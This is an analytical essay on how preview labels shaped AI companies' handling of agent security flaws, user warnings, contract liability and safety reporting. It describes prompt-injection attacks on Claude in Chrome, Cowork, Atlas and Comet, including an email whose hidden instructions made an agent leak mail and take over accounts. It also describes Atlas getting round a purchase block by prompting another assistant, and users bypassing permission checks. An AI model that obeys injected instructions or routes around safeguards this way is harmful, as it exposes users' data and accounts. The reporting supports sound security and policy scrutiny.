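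The label probably didn't cause the whole delay, since the flaw had already been open in Claude's chat service for eleven weeks. Supporters of early release could argue that the launch may have sped up the repair by bringing publicity, since the repair came about a month after PromptArmor's post. But Anthropic didn't need to release Cowork to customers to learn about this flaw. If it had started the repair in October, it might not have had to delay Cowork at all. Without that earlier start, waiting for the repair would have delayed Cowork by about five weeks.

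### Three reports about one tutorial

The Chrome extension has an onboarding feature, a short tutorial that lets Anthropic's web pages start sample tasks in Claude. Between December 2025 and May 2026, three groups of researchers reported ways to misuse it.

The first flaw, which the security company Koi named ShadowPrompt, let any website give Claude instructions as if the user had typed them. A victim only had to visit a malicious page, which could then tell Claude to read their Google Drive or send emails in their name. According to Koi's *ShadowPrompt*, Koi reported the flaw on December 26, Anthropic confirmed it the next day, and a fix reached the extension on January 15, 20 days after the report.

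The attack also relied on an outdated component from Arkose Labs, which supplies the puzzles that check whether a visitor is human. Anthropic closed Koi's report on January 27 but reopened it two days later because people who hadn't updated the extension were still at risk. Koi told Arkose about the component on February 3, and Arkose fixed it on February 19. Koi praises Anthropic's security team as responsive, and the decision to reopen the report suggests that Anthropic still cared about the flaw.

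Anthropic's January fix restricted the tutorial to pages on claude.ai itself but didn't check which program was running on those pages. On April 27, LayerX reported that another browser extension, even one with no special permissions, could run a script on those pages and give Claude orders. This flaw became known as ClaudeBleed. Anthropic replied the next day that it already had a report of the same problem and had written a fix that removed the affected code.

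The May 6 update kept that code and added approval steps instead, which LayerX found a way around. The update came nine days after LayerX's report, which is quick, but Anthropic had already known about the problem for an unknown length of time. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, counts ClaudeBleed as closed by September but acknowledges that researchers bypassed the May fix within a day. Anthropic itself considered the fix incomplete at first, telling the third group of researchers that the ClaudeBleed report "remains open pending a complete fix", according to The Hacker News (2026).

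That third group, Manifold Security, reported its findings on May 21. By then Anthropic had limited outside scripts to nine preset tasks, so attackers could no longer write their own instructions. But three of those tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar, and the extension didn't check whether a real person had clicked to start them. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* reports that the fix didn't restrict who could request the tasks.

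Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale for software flaws, and 9.6, or "critical", for users who had let Claude act without asking. Anthropic acknowledged the report within a day and then closed it as a duplicate of ClaudeBleed. It marked its internal report on the problem as resolved before June 9. On July 7, Manifold found the relevant code unchanged in version 1.0.80, eight releases after the version it had first tested. The Hacker News unpacked that version itself and confirmed the finding. Anthropic still had no patch on July 14, 54 days after the report.

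An attacker could use this flaw only if the victim had already installed a malicious extension. In the default mode, the victim would also have to approve the task. A security team could reasonably fix such a flaw after one that any website could exploit. The effort needed for the repair is a weaker excuse for delay, because Manifold's researcher thought one extra line of code would be enough, as TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* reports. Anthropic could probably also have switched off the tutorial while it worked on a complete fix, with little loss to people who already knew how to use the extension.

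Manifold also reported a setting that can start the extension with its permission checks off. Anthropic classed the report as "informative", a category for reports that a company considers useful but not in need of a fix, because only the extension itself could use the setting. Outsiders had no way to reach the setting in July, but Manifold worried that a later bug would give them one, removing the approval step that protected most users from the first flaw.

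### Attacks that may have no patch

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers and extensions. One began with an email containing invisible instructions. When the user asked Claude in Chrome to summarise the inbox, Claude leaked the user's Gmail, shared their whole Google Drive with the attacker, and helped the attacker take over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. The attack worked even in the mode in which Claude is meant to ask before acting, according to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*.

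Zenity had already reported these findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic had classed them as informative, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, which describes them as still unpatched in August. Zenity had also warned the public about the extension in general terms by January 7, when ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* (2026) passed the warning on.

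Anthropic's newer safeguards may make the attack fail more often without closing the route it used. A retest of Zenity's email against the August version would show whether they do.

OpenAI faced a similar problem with its browser, ChatGPT Atlas. Zenity showed that a single comment on a social media post could make Atlas send phishing messages to all of the user's WhatsApp contacts. In another attack, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from clicking the final button on an Amazon purchase, so Atlas prompted Amazon's own AI assistant to place the order. Zenity reported these attacks in January 2026. OpenAI acknowledged them, but SecurityWeek explains that they have no easy patch because they use the same abilities that make Atlas useful, which are reading web pages and acting on sites where the user is logged in.

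Zenity's chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, told the news site CTech that "this is not a bug we can patch away". Some of the companies issued fixes, while others argued that their products were working as intended, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*.

Perplexity was able to fix part of the problem in its Comet browser. On October 22, 2025, Zenity reported that a calendar invitation could make Comet read files on the user's computer and send them to an attacker. Perplexity rated the flaw critical and added a rule to the browser's code that stops the agent from opening local files, according to Zenity Labs. The first version of the rule came out on January 23, 2026, 93 days after the report. *PerplexedBrowser* records that Zenity got around it within four days and that Perplexity started on a second patch the same day. Zenity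 confirmed on February 13 that the second patch worked.

Perplexity could block Comet's access to local files but not to web pages, because an agent can more easily do without local files. The new rule limits what a hijacked Comet can steal but doesn't prevent hijacking. Borah, who works for the security company Akto, similarly distinguishes bugs, which companies can fix, from the authority an agent has while it works, which "no patch touches".

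The table collects these records. A flaw counts as known before launch only if someone had reported that particular flaw, since all of these companies already knew about prompt injection in general.

| Flaw | Known before launch? | Days to first fix | Did access widen meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork: file theft | Yes, for 79 days | About 113 | Yes, to the $20 plan |
| Chrome extension: ShadowPrompt | No | 20 | No change reported |
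| Chrome extension: ClaudeBleed | Unclear | 9 (partial fix) | No change reported |
| Chrome extension: Manifold's first finding | No | None by day 54 | Left beta in August |
| Chrome extension: Zenity's email attack | No | None after about seven months | Left beta in August |
| Comet: local files | No | 93 (first fix bypassed) | Already open to the public |
| Atlas: attacks across websites | No | None after at least six months | No change reported |

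Anthropic had heard about all four flaws in the Chrome extension before it dropped the beta label.

### How much the label explains

Slow repairs are common in ordinary software too. Researchers often give a company 90 days before they publish, and Zenity extended that to 120 for Perplexity. By that standard, Anthropic fixed ShadowPrompt quickly, Perplexity just missed the deadline with its first patch, and the Cowork repair was late. Perplexity's Comet was open to the general public at the time, while Anthropic's extension was in beta. If the beta label slowed repairs, Anthropic's fix to the extension should have been the slower of the two.

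Claude Code is an Anthropic product without a preview label. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in it that let a malicious project run commands before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for that agreement before it reads a project's settings. According to Rentier Digital, two flaws in Claude Code also received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. The Hacker News found no CVE entry for either of Manifold's findings about the beta product, and no public notice from Anthropic. Customers therefore had less official information about the beta product, but the reason might be how Anthropic judged the flaws rather than the beta label.

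The flaw most similar to Cowork's was in Superhuman, an established email app with an AI assistant. Hidden instructions in one email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's Google Form. As with Cowork, the software trusted an address where the attacker could also receive data. Willison credits Superhuman with treating this as a high-priority incident and fixing it. OpenAI also fixed a flaw in Connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as Google Drive. Zenity had shown that a document with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT search a user's files for secrets. Fortune's *Hacker, bodyguard, target* (2025) describes that attack, which Zenity presented at the previous year's Black Hat.

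In these cases, the type of flaw is a better predictor of whether it was fixed than the product's label. Companies closed specific routes for data to leak, in both previews and finished products, but did much less about attacks that exploit an agent's ordinary ability to read and act. A handful of published cases can't rule out a smaller effect of the label, especially since researchers are more likely to publicise dramatic failures than routine repairs.

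### Normalization or an ordinary backlog

Every large software company has a list of known flaws that it hasn't fixed. In an ordinary backlog, a report stays open until the company changes the code, and its severity rating changes only when someone learns something new about the danger. Until a serious flaw is fixed, the company avoids exposing more people to it or switches off the affected feature.

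A company that has normalized a flaw closes or downgrades reports without changing the product, and leaves even easy repairs undone.

The handling of ShadowPrompt looks like good ordinary practice. The repair of the Comet flaw also looks ordinary, though slow. Perplexity kept the flaw's rating at critical and patched the browser again when the first fix failed.

Cowork is harder to excuse, because Anthropic released it to people who don't program while knowing of a way to steal their files. Anthropic eventually fixed the flaw in a way that doesn't depend on the model's judgement or the user's attention. It also published a frank account of this and other failures. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a colleague tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious request, and Claude sent out login details in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's decision to run that exercise and publish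 the result suggests that it was still paying attention to its risks.

Manifold's first finding is the strongest evidence of normalization. Anthropic marked the underlying problem as resolved while the code stayed the same, much as NASA marked its O-ring problem closed in the month before Challenger. The explanation may be harmless, since Anthropic could have written a fix that it hadn't yet released, or decided that the remaining risk was too small to matter. But it had told LayerX in April that it was about to remove the affected code and then didn't, so outsiders had some reason to doubt a second assurance. Anthropic could have settled the matter by explaining what it meant by "resolved".

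The Black Hat attacks don't fit either description well. Anthropic and OpenAI say openly that prompt injection remains unsolved, so they have accepted the risk knowingly. If they kept removing limits while attacks this severe still worked, their decisions would look like normalization. The decisions would look like considered judgement if the companies could show that the attacks had become rare or less damaging.

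Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but "today that level of access is routine". It argues that better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, though each could now do more damage, and that holding agents back now means giving up more. As evidence, it reports that in an outside test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. These results give Anthropic a reason for its change of mind, which NASA's managers often lacked, but they don't show how much extra access the improvement justifies.

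### Leaving preview

The companies behind these agents haven't published measurable conditions that a feature must meet before it loses its label or reaches more people. Anthropic's goal for its Chrome pilot and OpenAI's goal for Operator didn't include a number. Customers can use Google Cloud's six-month average for previews to estimate how long the label will last, but not to find out what has to improve in that time.

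The labels on these agents have lasted from just under six months, for Operator, to about a year, for Claude in Chrome. Cowork lost its label within ten months.

In January, Anthropic's help page described Cowork as a research preview with "unique risks due to its agentic nature and internet access". By November, Cowork was available on every paid plan. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* had dropped the words "research preview" but kept the rest of the warning, and its advice to users was much the same as at launch. Anthropic had added protections, including a scan of outside content for hidden instructions, but the advice suggests that the original risk remained.

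Restrictions on the early releases have loosened for several reasons. Improved tests best explain why Anthropic no longer blocks financial sites in its Chrome extension. (Borah still lists these sites as blocked in September 2026, but alongside test results from the 2025 pilot.) Even in this case the evidence was incomplete, because Zenity's email attack, which took over several accounts, was still unpatched in August.

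Claude Code originally asked for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Partly for this reason, Anthropic relaxed supervision. It put the agent in a sandbox, which cut requests by 84%, and later added the automatic check known as auto mode. Anthropic says auto mode catches roughly 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

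It is hard to say whether that is safer than a tired user, because most of the requests were probably harmless and a careful user might also have approved 93% of them. To find out, Anthropic would need to compare the share of harmful actions that users and auto mode each stop, ideally on the same tasks.

Cowork users can now approve actions themselves, leave the decision to an automatic check, or skip approvals altogether. In the last mode, according to Anthropic, "nothing checks" Claude's actions, although Claude must still ask before it permanently deletes a file. Anthropic has kept this safeguard through every change so far, perhaps because it rarely interrupts people and it prevents a loss they can't reverse.

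Anthropic loosened another of Cowork's protections to make the product more reliable. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so nothing outside it could grant Claude an exception. But Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the part that directs Claude's work outside and left only the code Claude runs inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and websites that code can reach. That may well be true, but Anthropic made the change to fix the failures, not because a test had shown the extra isolation to be unnecessary.

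A company could write exit criteria that cover repairs as well as test scores. It might promise not to widen access or remove a label while a reported route to data theft or account takeover has gone unfixed for more than 90 days, unless it publishes its reasons for accepting the risk. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have released Claude in Chrome to everyone in August 2026, but only after stopping Zenity's email attack, reported seven months earlier, or publishing its reasons for accepting the risk.

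## Whether warnings and opt-in switches give users a real choice

When a company releases a feature with a flaw it can't fully fix, it often keeps the feature off by default, adds a warning and lets users decide whether to switch it on, as OpenAI did with developer mode, which it called "powerful but dangerous". This can be fair, since some people gain much more from an agent than others. But for the choice to be real, users need to know what could go wrong and roughly how likely it is. They also need advice they can follow, and a safer way to do the task if they decide against the feature.

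Companies often warn users about a risk without saying how likely it is. A warning about prompt injection would be equally accurate whether the agent fails against one attack in a thousand or one in six.

### OpenAI's Elevated Risk labels

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced an "Elevated Risk" label for a short list of existing features in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and its coding agent, Codex. The label applies to features that connect to a network and create risks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. The most common is prompt injection, according to OpenAI's help page, *Elevated Risk labels*. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that some users may be comfortable with the risks and should be able to decide for themselves.

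OpenAI gives the example of a developer who lets Codex use the internet to look up documentation. The settings screen shows the label next to an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when access is appropriate. The explanation is much more useful than the word "beta" because it describes a particular danger as the developer decides. The same screen lets the developer limit Codex to chosen websites and certain request types. The developer can also leave access off and look up the documentation without Codex, so this example comes close to a real choice.

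The label has only one level, and OpenAI doesn't publish an attack success rate with it. Users can't tell whether one labelled feature is ten times as risky as another. Even a single test result, published with the test's name and date, would give them some idea of the risk.

OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once it determines that better security has "sufficiently mitigated" the risks for general use. It hasn't said what result would be sufficient, so if it removes a label, users won't know whether attacks succeed less often or OpenAI has become more willing to accept them.

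### Lockdown Mode

On the same day, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that makes it harder for an attacker to get data out of ChatGPT. OpenAI offered it first to organisations and extended it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting turns off features including agent mode, deep research and file downloads. ChatGPT can still search the web, but only through stored copies of pages, so it sends no live requests that could carry stolen data to an attacker.

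Hidden instructions can still reach the model in Lockdown Mode, such as through an uploaded file, and cause a wrong answer. The setting mainly blocks the last step of data theft. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approved of the restrictions because they don't depend on an AI model that an attacker could also fool. But he pointed out that the existence of Lockdown Mode implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data.

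People can turn the setting off for a single chat, which makes it a practical alternative for many tasks. A lawyer, for example, could keep it on for client documents and turn it off to look for a restaurant. It is less useful to someone who needs an agent, because it disables agent mode without offering a safer version. It also has no effect on network access in Codex, OpenAI's own example of a labelled feature.

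At launch, OpenAI said most users didn't need Lockdown Mode and suggested it for people such as executives at prominent organisations. Such people may be the most likely to face a targeted attack, but someone with medical records in their email could lose just as much to an indiscriminate one. That person might reasonably conclude from OpenAI's description that the setting wasn't for them.

### Microsoft's experimental agents in Windows

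On November 17, 2025, Microsoft began gradually releasing experimental agent features to Windows Insiders, its volunteer testers. The features, which are off by default, let an agent such as Copilot Actions click, type and work with files in the background. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) warns that malicious content in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions and lead to "data exfiltration or malware installation".

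That warning is more concrete than "Elevated Risk", but it also leaves out how likely an attack is to succeed. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* reports that Microsoft told people to enable the setting only "if you understand the security implications". Even a careful reader of Microsoft's page would learn what could happen but not how often to expect it.

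Only an administrator can turn the setting on, and it then applies to every account on the computer. On a shared family computer, one parent would be choosing for everyone. Turning the setting on doesn't start an agent in anyone's account, and it adds some protection by giving each agent an account separate from the user's. But other people who use the computer may never see the warning that the administrator accepted.

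At first, an agent that needed a user's files could read and change everything in six folders, including Documents, Downloads and Pictures. Users could limit this access only by turning the whole setting off. Someone who wanted help sorting photos might have had to expose their tax returns as well.

By December 5, newer preview versions of Windows asked before giving an agent access, and users could choose "always", "ask every time" or "never" for each agent. The choice still covered all six folders together, but users could now make it themselves, where previously only an administrator could. Microsoft had promised to add finer controls during the preview, and it delivered this one in less than three weeks.

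### Who bears the loss

On its help page, OpenAI excludes features with the Elevated Risk label from its "standard representations and warranties", the contractual promises it makes about finished services, and describes them as "early access". Under its *Service terms*, early access features are "Beta Services", and OpenAI doesn't promise that content in them will be secure or won't be lost or damaged. OpenAI therefore uses the same label to warn of data theft and to exclude any promise that the data will be safe.

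For an individual, the exclusion probably makes little difference. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) already offer every consumer service "as is" and limit OpenAI's total liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, or $100 if that is more. If a Plus subscriber who had paid $20 a month for a year lost $5,000 because an attacker hijacked an agent, they could recover at most $240 under these terms, with or without the label. The terms also exclude damages for indirect losses and lost data. These limits apply only as far as the law allows, and OpenAI has separate terms for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

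A business may have more to lose, because its contract can include promises that don't extend to beta features. According to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, OpenAI's business terms offer beta services on a "use at your own risk" basis and exclude all liability for them. OpenAI also offers no indemnity (a promise to cover the cost of certain claims by outsiders) for these services. The indemnities in its service terms mainly cover claims that ChatGPT's output infringes someone's intellectual property, so they would rarely help a company after an agent leaked its files.

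Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* provide beta and preview services to business customers "as-is", with limited liability and no indemnity. An earlier version described these services as "not suitable for production use", meaning real work. Anthropic later softened this to "may not be suitable" but kept the exclusions. Google Cloud makes no contractual promise to customers about the reliability of its previews. Microsoft's support page for the Windows features doesn't mention who would pay for a loss.

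Anthropic's consumer terms also provide its services and the actions Claude takes "as is". ConductAtlas' *Services Provided As-Is Without Warranty* counts such clauses on 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks. Consumers who wait for a feature to leave preview therefore probably won't get a much stronger contract, though they may get a safer product.

OpenAI's terms for Dots make users responsible for what their agents do, whatever the label. Users must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes reviewing the agent's actions and messages. This division of responsibility is reasonable only if people can review them well.

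### Lessons from browser warnings

*Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a laboratory study in which more than half of the participants ignored browser warnings about insecure connections. In another, 53% clicked through a warning on an online banking site and entered their passwords.

Later results were much better. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) describes a study of more than 25 million warnings in real browsers, which found that modern designs protected people well from malicious websites. The same paper reports an experiment in which 79% of participants heeded a warning that interrupted them, while 13% heeded a contextual warning, which didn't interrupt. *On the Feasibility of Fine-Grained TLS Security Configurations in Web Browsers* (2018) notes that people also tend to ignore passive signs such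 as the browser's padlock.

Those high rates probably don't apply to a warning on a settings screen. A modern browser warns the user when it detects a problem with a particular page, and the user usually loses little by turning back. A person reading an Elevated Risk label already wants the feature, and no attack is under way. Months may pass between accepting the warning and encountering a hostile page. The browser evidence better supports a monitor that pauses an agent when it detects a likely attack, as Operator's did.

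People stop noticing warnings they see often. Brain scans show that the response to a security warning weakens on the second viewing and on each one after that, though it recovers after a break. This is a much bigger problem for an agent that asks permission every few minutes than for a switch that someone sees once.

### Approval requests from agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a direct test of how well people review an agent's requests. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code, and partway through each session the text of one permission request was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 earlier requests. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

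Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it stood to benefit if the testers did poorly. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. These problems are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap, but the result covers only commands that were obviously dangerous.

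In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but users still appear more willing to judge a whole plan than one command among dozens.

Programmers may not be typical users of personal agents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 Americans who don't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the tasks they had given it, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. For another, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred the rest to the user. A third group set its own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private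 data.

| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Average requests per person | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, every time | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model, then user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked about an action nobody had requested, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Participants in all three groups still reported a high degree of control, so a company can't treat users' sense of control as evidence that its permission settings protect them.

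Not every approval in this study was a mistake. Among the 34 people who decided every time, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but 12 let it read their private messages. None of the actions came from an attacker, and no real money or data was at stake. The group with its own rules included people recruited later, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

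Yan's participants blocked a much larger share of unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did, even though many of those actions were far less dangerous. They may have done better because the requests were in plain language and there were only 18 of them, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

A clearly worded permission request doesn't help if it leaves out the harmful part. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to run an ordinary build command. If the project includes a malicious component, that command can also read the user's login keys, and the request wouldn't show this. The paper analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files and counts the user who reviews requests as one of three sources of failure, along with the model and the software that carries out its commands.

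*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software workers about permission requests. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". These are self-reports, so the true level of care may be lower.

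In the same survey, 58.9% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which personal agents such as Dots are built to use. The respondents mostly had coding agents in mind, which seldom need email access, so they might answer differently about an assistant they wanted to handle their mail. Still, many people who know these tools well would refuse a kind of access that companies now offer to the general public.

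### Whether refusing an option would backfire

Companies can reply that withholding a risky feature would push people towards less safe alternatives. For example, someone who can't use an official agent with warnings and monitoring might install an unofficial one that has neither.

Claude Code provides some evidence that some users turn off safeguards that interrupt their work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that some people use the "dangerously-skip-permissions" setting to avoid constant permission requests. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Zhong and colleagues similarly found that when a sandbox blocks legitimate work and the agent keeps asking to leave it, users eventually turn the sandbox off.

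These users bypassed tiresome safeguards but stayed with the product, and the evidence doesn't show how many would leave for a less protected rival. Anthropic also supplied the bypass, so it could have allowed its use only inside a sandbox. A proper test of the companies' argument would compare which tools similar users choose with and without access to a risky feature.

Companies also have options besides offering a risky feature or withholding it. In *Microsoft Execution Containers*, an October 2026 announcement about limiting agents through set policies, Microsoft acknowledged that customers can feel they have only two options, one of which is to give agents unrestricted access. Such policies could let people use an agent without approving each action or trusting it with everything.

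Anthropic has tried to make the safer option less tiresome. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans began in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another default. Users can still bypass the checks. If far fewer now do, most of those who bypassed them before were probably trying to avoid interruptions, and a warning about the danger would have done little to change their minds.

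## How the labels affect safety reports and legal duties

A company can use a beta label to promise its customers less, because it writes the contract. Its duties to the public come from pledges to governments and from laws, which it can't rewrite. But it can argue, as Google did in 2025, that those duties don't apply yet because the product hasn't been fully released.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On March 25, 2025, Google released the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. Google said the model beat competitors by "meaningful margins" but did not publish a model card, a developer's report on a model's tests and risks.

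On April 3 Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model card was missing because the release was experimental. According to TIME, Doshi said that Google used experimental releases to offer a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and that it had already run safety tests and would publish the card at the production launch. Yet days earlier Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

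| Date in 2025 | What Google published or disclosed | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | The model, with no safety report | 0 |
| April 16 | A short model card, alongside a "Preview" version | 22 |
| April 28 | A 17-page update with results of specific safety tests | 34 |
| Late June | A longer technical report | About 90 |
| August 29 | The names of some outside testers | 157 |

The card appeared when the label changed, although the model had hardly changed. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, describes the April "Preview" as essentially the same model as the earlier "Experimental" release. Google's own naming supports this. When the company released a newer version in May, it relabelled the card's "Preview" model as "Experimental (03-25)".

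Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the March model reached an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks in testing. Google sets these thresholds well below the level at which it thinks a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm, and the model didn't reach that level. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on protections. That seems sensible, but outsiders couldn't examine the detailed results until the model had been public for more than a month.

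### Whether Google broke its pledges

Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, list three sets of voluntary commitments Google had made. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. That October, it accepted a similar G7 code. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to explain how outsiders such as governments helped assess them.

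Google called the suggestion that it had broken its pledges to publish reports "inaccurate", Fortune reported. It has a reasonable defence on timing, because the pledges set no deadline. But that defence doesn't depend on the "experimental" label and would apply equally to a finished product. It would also let a company publish its report a year after release.

Google's position on outside testing was weaker. In April it didn't answer direct questions about whether the UK's AI Security Institute had examined the model. The April 28 update mentioned outside testers without naming them. In August Google told TIME that it had shared the model with specialists including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and with the institute, which received it only after the public release. Google had promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so the late access may not have broken a pledge,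 but it meant that the institute's findings couldn't have influenced the decision to release.

Google gave those answers as 60 British parliamentarians accused it of a "troubling breach of trust". Their open letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), argued that calling a publicly accessible model experimental "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations". The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the agencies and outside groups that test each model. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google said it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks. In that reply, Google didn't address the request to treat publicly available models as deployed.

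The parliamentarians' definition would easily settle the Gemini case. It is less useful for a pilot with 1,000 subscribers, which is not open to everyone but does expose people who aren't professional testers.

### Other reasons for late reports

Companies have delayed or skipped safety reports without relying on an experimental label. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. It published none for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that this was "not a frontier model". TIME reported in late August that xAI had still not released a safety report for Grok 4, which came out in July. Google might therefore have delayed its report even without the "experimental" label, and given another reason or none.

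Companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies for testing models for catastrophic risks and adding safeguards, also depend on definitions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability, and during development for a model with "Critical" capability, whether or not it plans to release the model. A company can't postpone the safeguards required during development by calling a release a preview, because that requirement applies before any release.

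In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. The group argued that a model with this rating needed safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently over long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI also had no definitive test for this kind of independence and relied on substitute measures.

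The dispute shows how much can depend on a clause that the company wrote itself, although it wasn't about a preview. It also mattered legally because a California law had made such frameworks binding a month earlier. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

### California's definition of "deploy"

That law, SB 53, applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A model card that contains this information meets the reporting requirement.

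The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" broadly, as letting an outside party use, change or copy a model, or build it into other software. The only exception is access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The definition doesn't mention betas or previews, and it sets no limit on the number of users or the length of a trial.

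The exception clearly suits specialists whom a company recruits to attack an unreleased model, but it less obviously covers a public preview. If Google repeated the Gemini release today, it could cite Doshi's explanation that it wanted feedback to improve the model. A prosecutor could cite Google's announcement that it wanted more people to have the model as soon as possible, and the millions who were using it for their own work. The prosecutor would probably have the better argument, because the exception depends on the release's primary purpose. Every AI company collects feedback from its customers, so if that were enough, almost any launch could count as an evaluation and the duty to report would have little effect.

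It is less clear whether the exception covers a small preview of a new model. The developer's case would be stronger if it chose participants for what they can test, gave them tasks and ended the trial on a fixed date, and weaker if it charged for access and advertised the model as a tool for everyday work. These are inferences from the wording of the exception, which still appears to be untested in court.

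The exception may not matter for the agents involved in most of the disputed launches. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new or substantially modified model. Connecting an existing model to a browser or a mailbox greatly increases what can go wrong, but it may not count as modifying the model. Anthropic could therefore have launched Claude for Chrome as a finished product without having to publish a new report under this law. Each large developer also describes in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

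### Incidents during testing

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. This duty applies even if a company keeps the model in preview or never releases it, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, whether or not those models are released. The public can't see these summaries.

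But few incidents qualify. Most of the categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A hijacked agent that empties one person's mailbox falls far below these thresholds, whether it is a preview or a finished product.

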